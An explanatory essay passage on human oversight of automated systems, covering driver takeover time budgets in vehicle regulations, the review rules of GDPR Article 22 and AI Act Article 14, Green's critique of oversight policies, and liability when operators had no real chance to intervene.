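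According to AUTOCRYPT's *The UN GTR for ADS*, a technology supplier's summary, a car that relies on a driver must check that the driver is ready before handing over. If the driver doesn't respond, the car must bring itself to a safe state. The drafters relied more on manufacturers' safety arguments and on monitoring cars in use than on strict pass-or-fail tests, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft* (2026). A manufacturer could therefore support its choice of time budget with evidence about people driving its own cars, which might work better than one figure for every car. Much would depend on how rigorously the approval authority tested that evidence, and averages from small simulator studies should not be enough.

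GlobalAutoRegs summarises changes that Canada, Finland, the Netherlands, Norway and the European Transport Safety Council proposed in October 2026. If the driver were not "suitably engaged" when the available time ran out, the car would have to end the handover and bring itself to a safe state. If there were too little time for a handover, the car would have to bring itself to a safe state without attempting one. Suitably engaged drivers would have to be physically able to reach and operate the controls from their position, and they would have to have responded appropriately to the change of control. They could look at several areas relevant to driving instead of just one. The car would give up control gradually and could take it back if the driver was not driving safely.

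These proposals address the main finding of the takeover experiments, that drivers can have their hands on the wheel before they understand the situation. But they could also create a new problem, because a stricter test of engagement will sometimes reject a driver who is right. In one trial of backup automation, drivers tried to avoid an obstacle but couldn't get control back from the car.

The United States has taken a looser approach. GlobalAutoRegs reports that NHTSA is updating its voluntary guidance on automated driving and will take comments until July 2027.

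### Decisions about people

The driving rules at least give a number of seconds that researchers can test, but Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) and Article 14 of its AI Act set no minimum time for review.

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right, with several exceptions, not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. In guidance adopted in 2018, European data protection authorities said that an organisation cannot avoid the article by having an employee approve whatever the computer proposes. The employee's role must be more than a token gesture, and the employee must have the authority and competence to change the decision. In 2023, the EU's highest court ruled in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA that calculating a credit score can itself be an automated decision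 if a lender draws strongly on the score.

Outsiders cannot easily tell whether a review is a token one. Officials in Catalonia disagree with the software that rates prisoners' risk of reoffending only 3.2 per cent of the time. They could be rubber-stamping its ratings, or the software could be wrong 3.2 per cent of the time and the officials could be catching every error. A regulator would need to know whether they disagree in the right cases.

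Article 14 of the AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, override it, stop it, and remain aware of automation bias, which the article names. Such awareness is unlikely to be enough. Participants in the face-matching experiment knew how accurate the system was and still abandoned many correct answers, and the Volvo drivers had heard that they would have to deal with objects in the lane.

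For systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical features, Article 14 generally requires two competent people to confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it. This helps less if both reviewers make the same mistakes. If each misses half of the false matches, a quarter will get past both when their mistakes are independent, but half will when both miss the same difficult faces. Showing both reviewers the machine's answer first makes shared mistakes more likely.

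Article 14 of the EU's AI Act was originally due to apply to most high-risk systems from 2 August 2026. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing this to December 2027 at the latest for uses such as recruitment and credit scoring, and to August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. The amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, has since entered into force, so Article 14 probably doesn't yet bind most of these systems. Article 14 doesn't apply directly to cars, which the EU regulates through vehicle approval, and the Act exempts military systems, so many of the decisions with the shortest deadlines are outside its scope.

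Without a minimum review time, an employer's workload targets determine how long each review lasts. An official who must check 500 cases in an eight-hour day has less than a minute for each. A fixed minimum would not suit every decision, since some cases are obvious and others need an hour. But an organisation could reasonably be required to show that its reviewers find errors at the pace it sets.

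The EDPS's 2025 paper, which offers practical advice and no legal interpretation, matches the evidence more closely. It concentrates on real-time oversight, when a person can still step in before an output takes effect. Such oversight works only if the person has enough time to react and an interface that helps them do so. The EDPS also warns against assuming that a system will hand over control in unusual cases, because it may not detect that a case is unusual. It advises organisations to presume that decisions are automated where staff rely heavily on a system's recommendations.

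One of its examples shows that oversight can exist without power. In 2020, England's exam regulator, Ofqual, used an algorithm to standardise school grades, and about 40 per cent of students received lower grades than their teachers had predicted. Ofqual's external advisory group couldn't change how the algorithm was applied. Time pressure had little to do with this failure, and a longer review would not have corrected it.

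### Green's objection and the replies

*The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2022) examined 41 laws, proposals and policy documents from around the world. Twenty restrict decisions made solely by automated means. Others go further. Canada, for example, requires a person to make the final decision when federal agencies use high-risk systems. Green found that the policies rarely cite evidence that oversight works, and those that discuss evidence mostly express doubts, especially about people relying too much on the machine.

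Green argues that people can't reliably do what these policies require, and that the policies therefore make matters worse. An agency that might have had to abandon a faulty or unfair algorithm can keep it by adding a reviewer. The reviewer's presence reassures the public, and when something goes wrong, the agency and the software company can blame a junior employee who had little chance of preventing it.

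He opposes letting the algorithms decide alone. He proposes that an agency first justify in writing why an algorithm suits the decision and show evidence that the planned oversight works. The public would then review the justification, and the agency could use the algorithm only after approval.

A reviewer who catches some errors is better than none only if those corrections prevent more harm than the reviewer causes by overruling correct outputs. In the face-matching experiment, participants introduced more than seven errors for each one they corrected. Reviewers like these would be worth having only if an uncaught machine error did more than seven times as much harm as a correct output wrongly overruled. That could be true for a stop button on a factory robot, where an unnecessary stop delays work by a few minutes but a worker can lose a hand if the robot isn't stopped. It seems much less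 likely for routine passport checks.

Skilled reviewers may do far better than the participants in a web experiment. In the Swedish breast-screening trial, human readers working with AI found more cancers than standard reading did. Green's proposal would allow such a system because evidence supports it. The disagreement is about whether, before such evidence exists, an agency may assume that oversight works.

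Another reply is that people affected by a decision need someone who can listen to them, explain the decision and change it. Green accepts much of this, and agrees that individual justice requires human judgement where a decision depends on ethics or personal circumstances. But someone can be accountable without giving the final approval to each decision. A welfare office can hear appeals, with time to look at the file, and the head of the agency can answer for buying the software.

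Green's demand for evidence would be easier to meet in some fields than in others. A passport authority could slip 100 known mismatches into its officers' ordinary work. If they caught 60, the true rate would probably be between about 50 and 70 per cent, which is precise enough to decide whether the check is useful. A carmaker can't put obstacles in front of its customers to test them. Track tests and crash records provide some evidence, but they don't show how often ordinary drivers would catch a rare failure after a year without one. Public approval also takes time, and delaying a system that is better than the existing officials harms people too.

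### Liability when the operator had no real chance

A rule that gives the driver ten seconds to take over may also affect who is to blame for an accident after that time runs out. Ji Xuehong, who heads an automotive research centre at North China University of Technology, interprets the Chinese standard as making the manufacturer responsible for accidents the car causes within its operating limits, and the driver responsible after failing to take over within ten seconds of a request (经济参考报, *适用于L3级和L4级 自动驾驶系统安全要求国标发布*, 2026).

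Chinese courts may not divide responsibility so clearly. *Chinese Automated Driving Standards* (2026), an AI-assisted guide that says it is not authoritative, summarises an opinion that the Supreme People's Court issued on 7 September 2026. Under that opinion, compensation still depends on the Civil Code and the traffic-safety law, and victims can still claim against a manufacturer if a defect caused the crash. A revised traffic law with a chapter on automated cars is still a draft.

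A strict ten-second rule would be harsh on some drivers. Three drivers on the Volvo track took ten seconds or more to switch off the automation. One had her feet up on the seat, and it seems fair to hold her partly responsible. The other two had trouble with the buttons, and if they had crashed, the rule would have made a problem with the controls look like driver error.

Drivers who respond in time can also face an unfair share of the blame, since drivers' attention took about 15 seconds to recover in Pipkorn's road test. Someone who takes over after eight seconds and crashes after 12 is legally driving, but may not yet understand the traffic. A joint report by the Scottish Law Commission and the Law Commission of England and Wales therefore lists "sufficient time to gain situational awareness" among the requirements for a takeover request. Under Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, which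 followed that work, the person in the driving seat is generally immune from prosecution for how the car drives itself, but loses this protection when the period for taking over ends, so the fairness of the rule depends on how long that period is.

The FIA's *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* argues that responsibility should not pass to the user while the system is driving. That is a sound starting point for Level 3, but it doesn't settle Level 2 cases, where the driver is responsible throughout and may get no warning before the car makes a mistake.

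The Tempe crash shows how blame can fall on the operator. Prosecutors decided in 2019 that Uber was not criminally liable. The operator pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation. She had some chance to prevent the crash, but Uber's choices about staffing, supervision and alerts had made her task harder, and those choices created risk whether or not she was at fault.

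An operator who could not have understood the danger and acted in time should not be blamed for failing to do so. Responsibility should then fall on whoever decided how much time, information or authority the operator would have. For a car, this will usually be the manufacturer, and for a welfare decision, the agency. The victim need not wait for responsibility to be settled, because an insurer can pay compensation first and recover the money from the responsible party later.

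Manufacturers could object that drivers who face no penalty will ignore requests or go to sleep. That is a good reason to penalise drivers who make themselves unavailable, but not someone who stops watching a permitted film and responds as fast as people generally can.

To tell these drivers apart, a court needs to know when the car detected the danger, when it made the request and what the driver did next. Regulation 157 requires cars to store data on the interactions between the system and the driver. The Chinese court's opinion allows judges to order manufacturers and others who hold such data to hand over true and complete records. Without these records, a driver who had two seconds to respond, rather than ten, may be unable to prove it.
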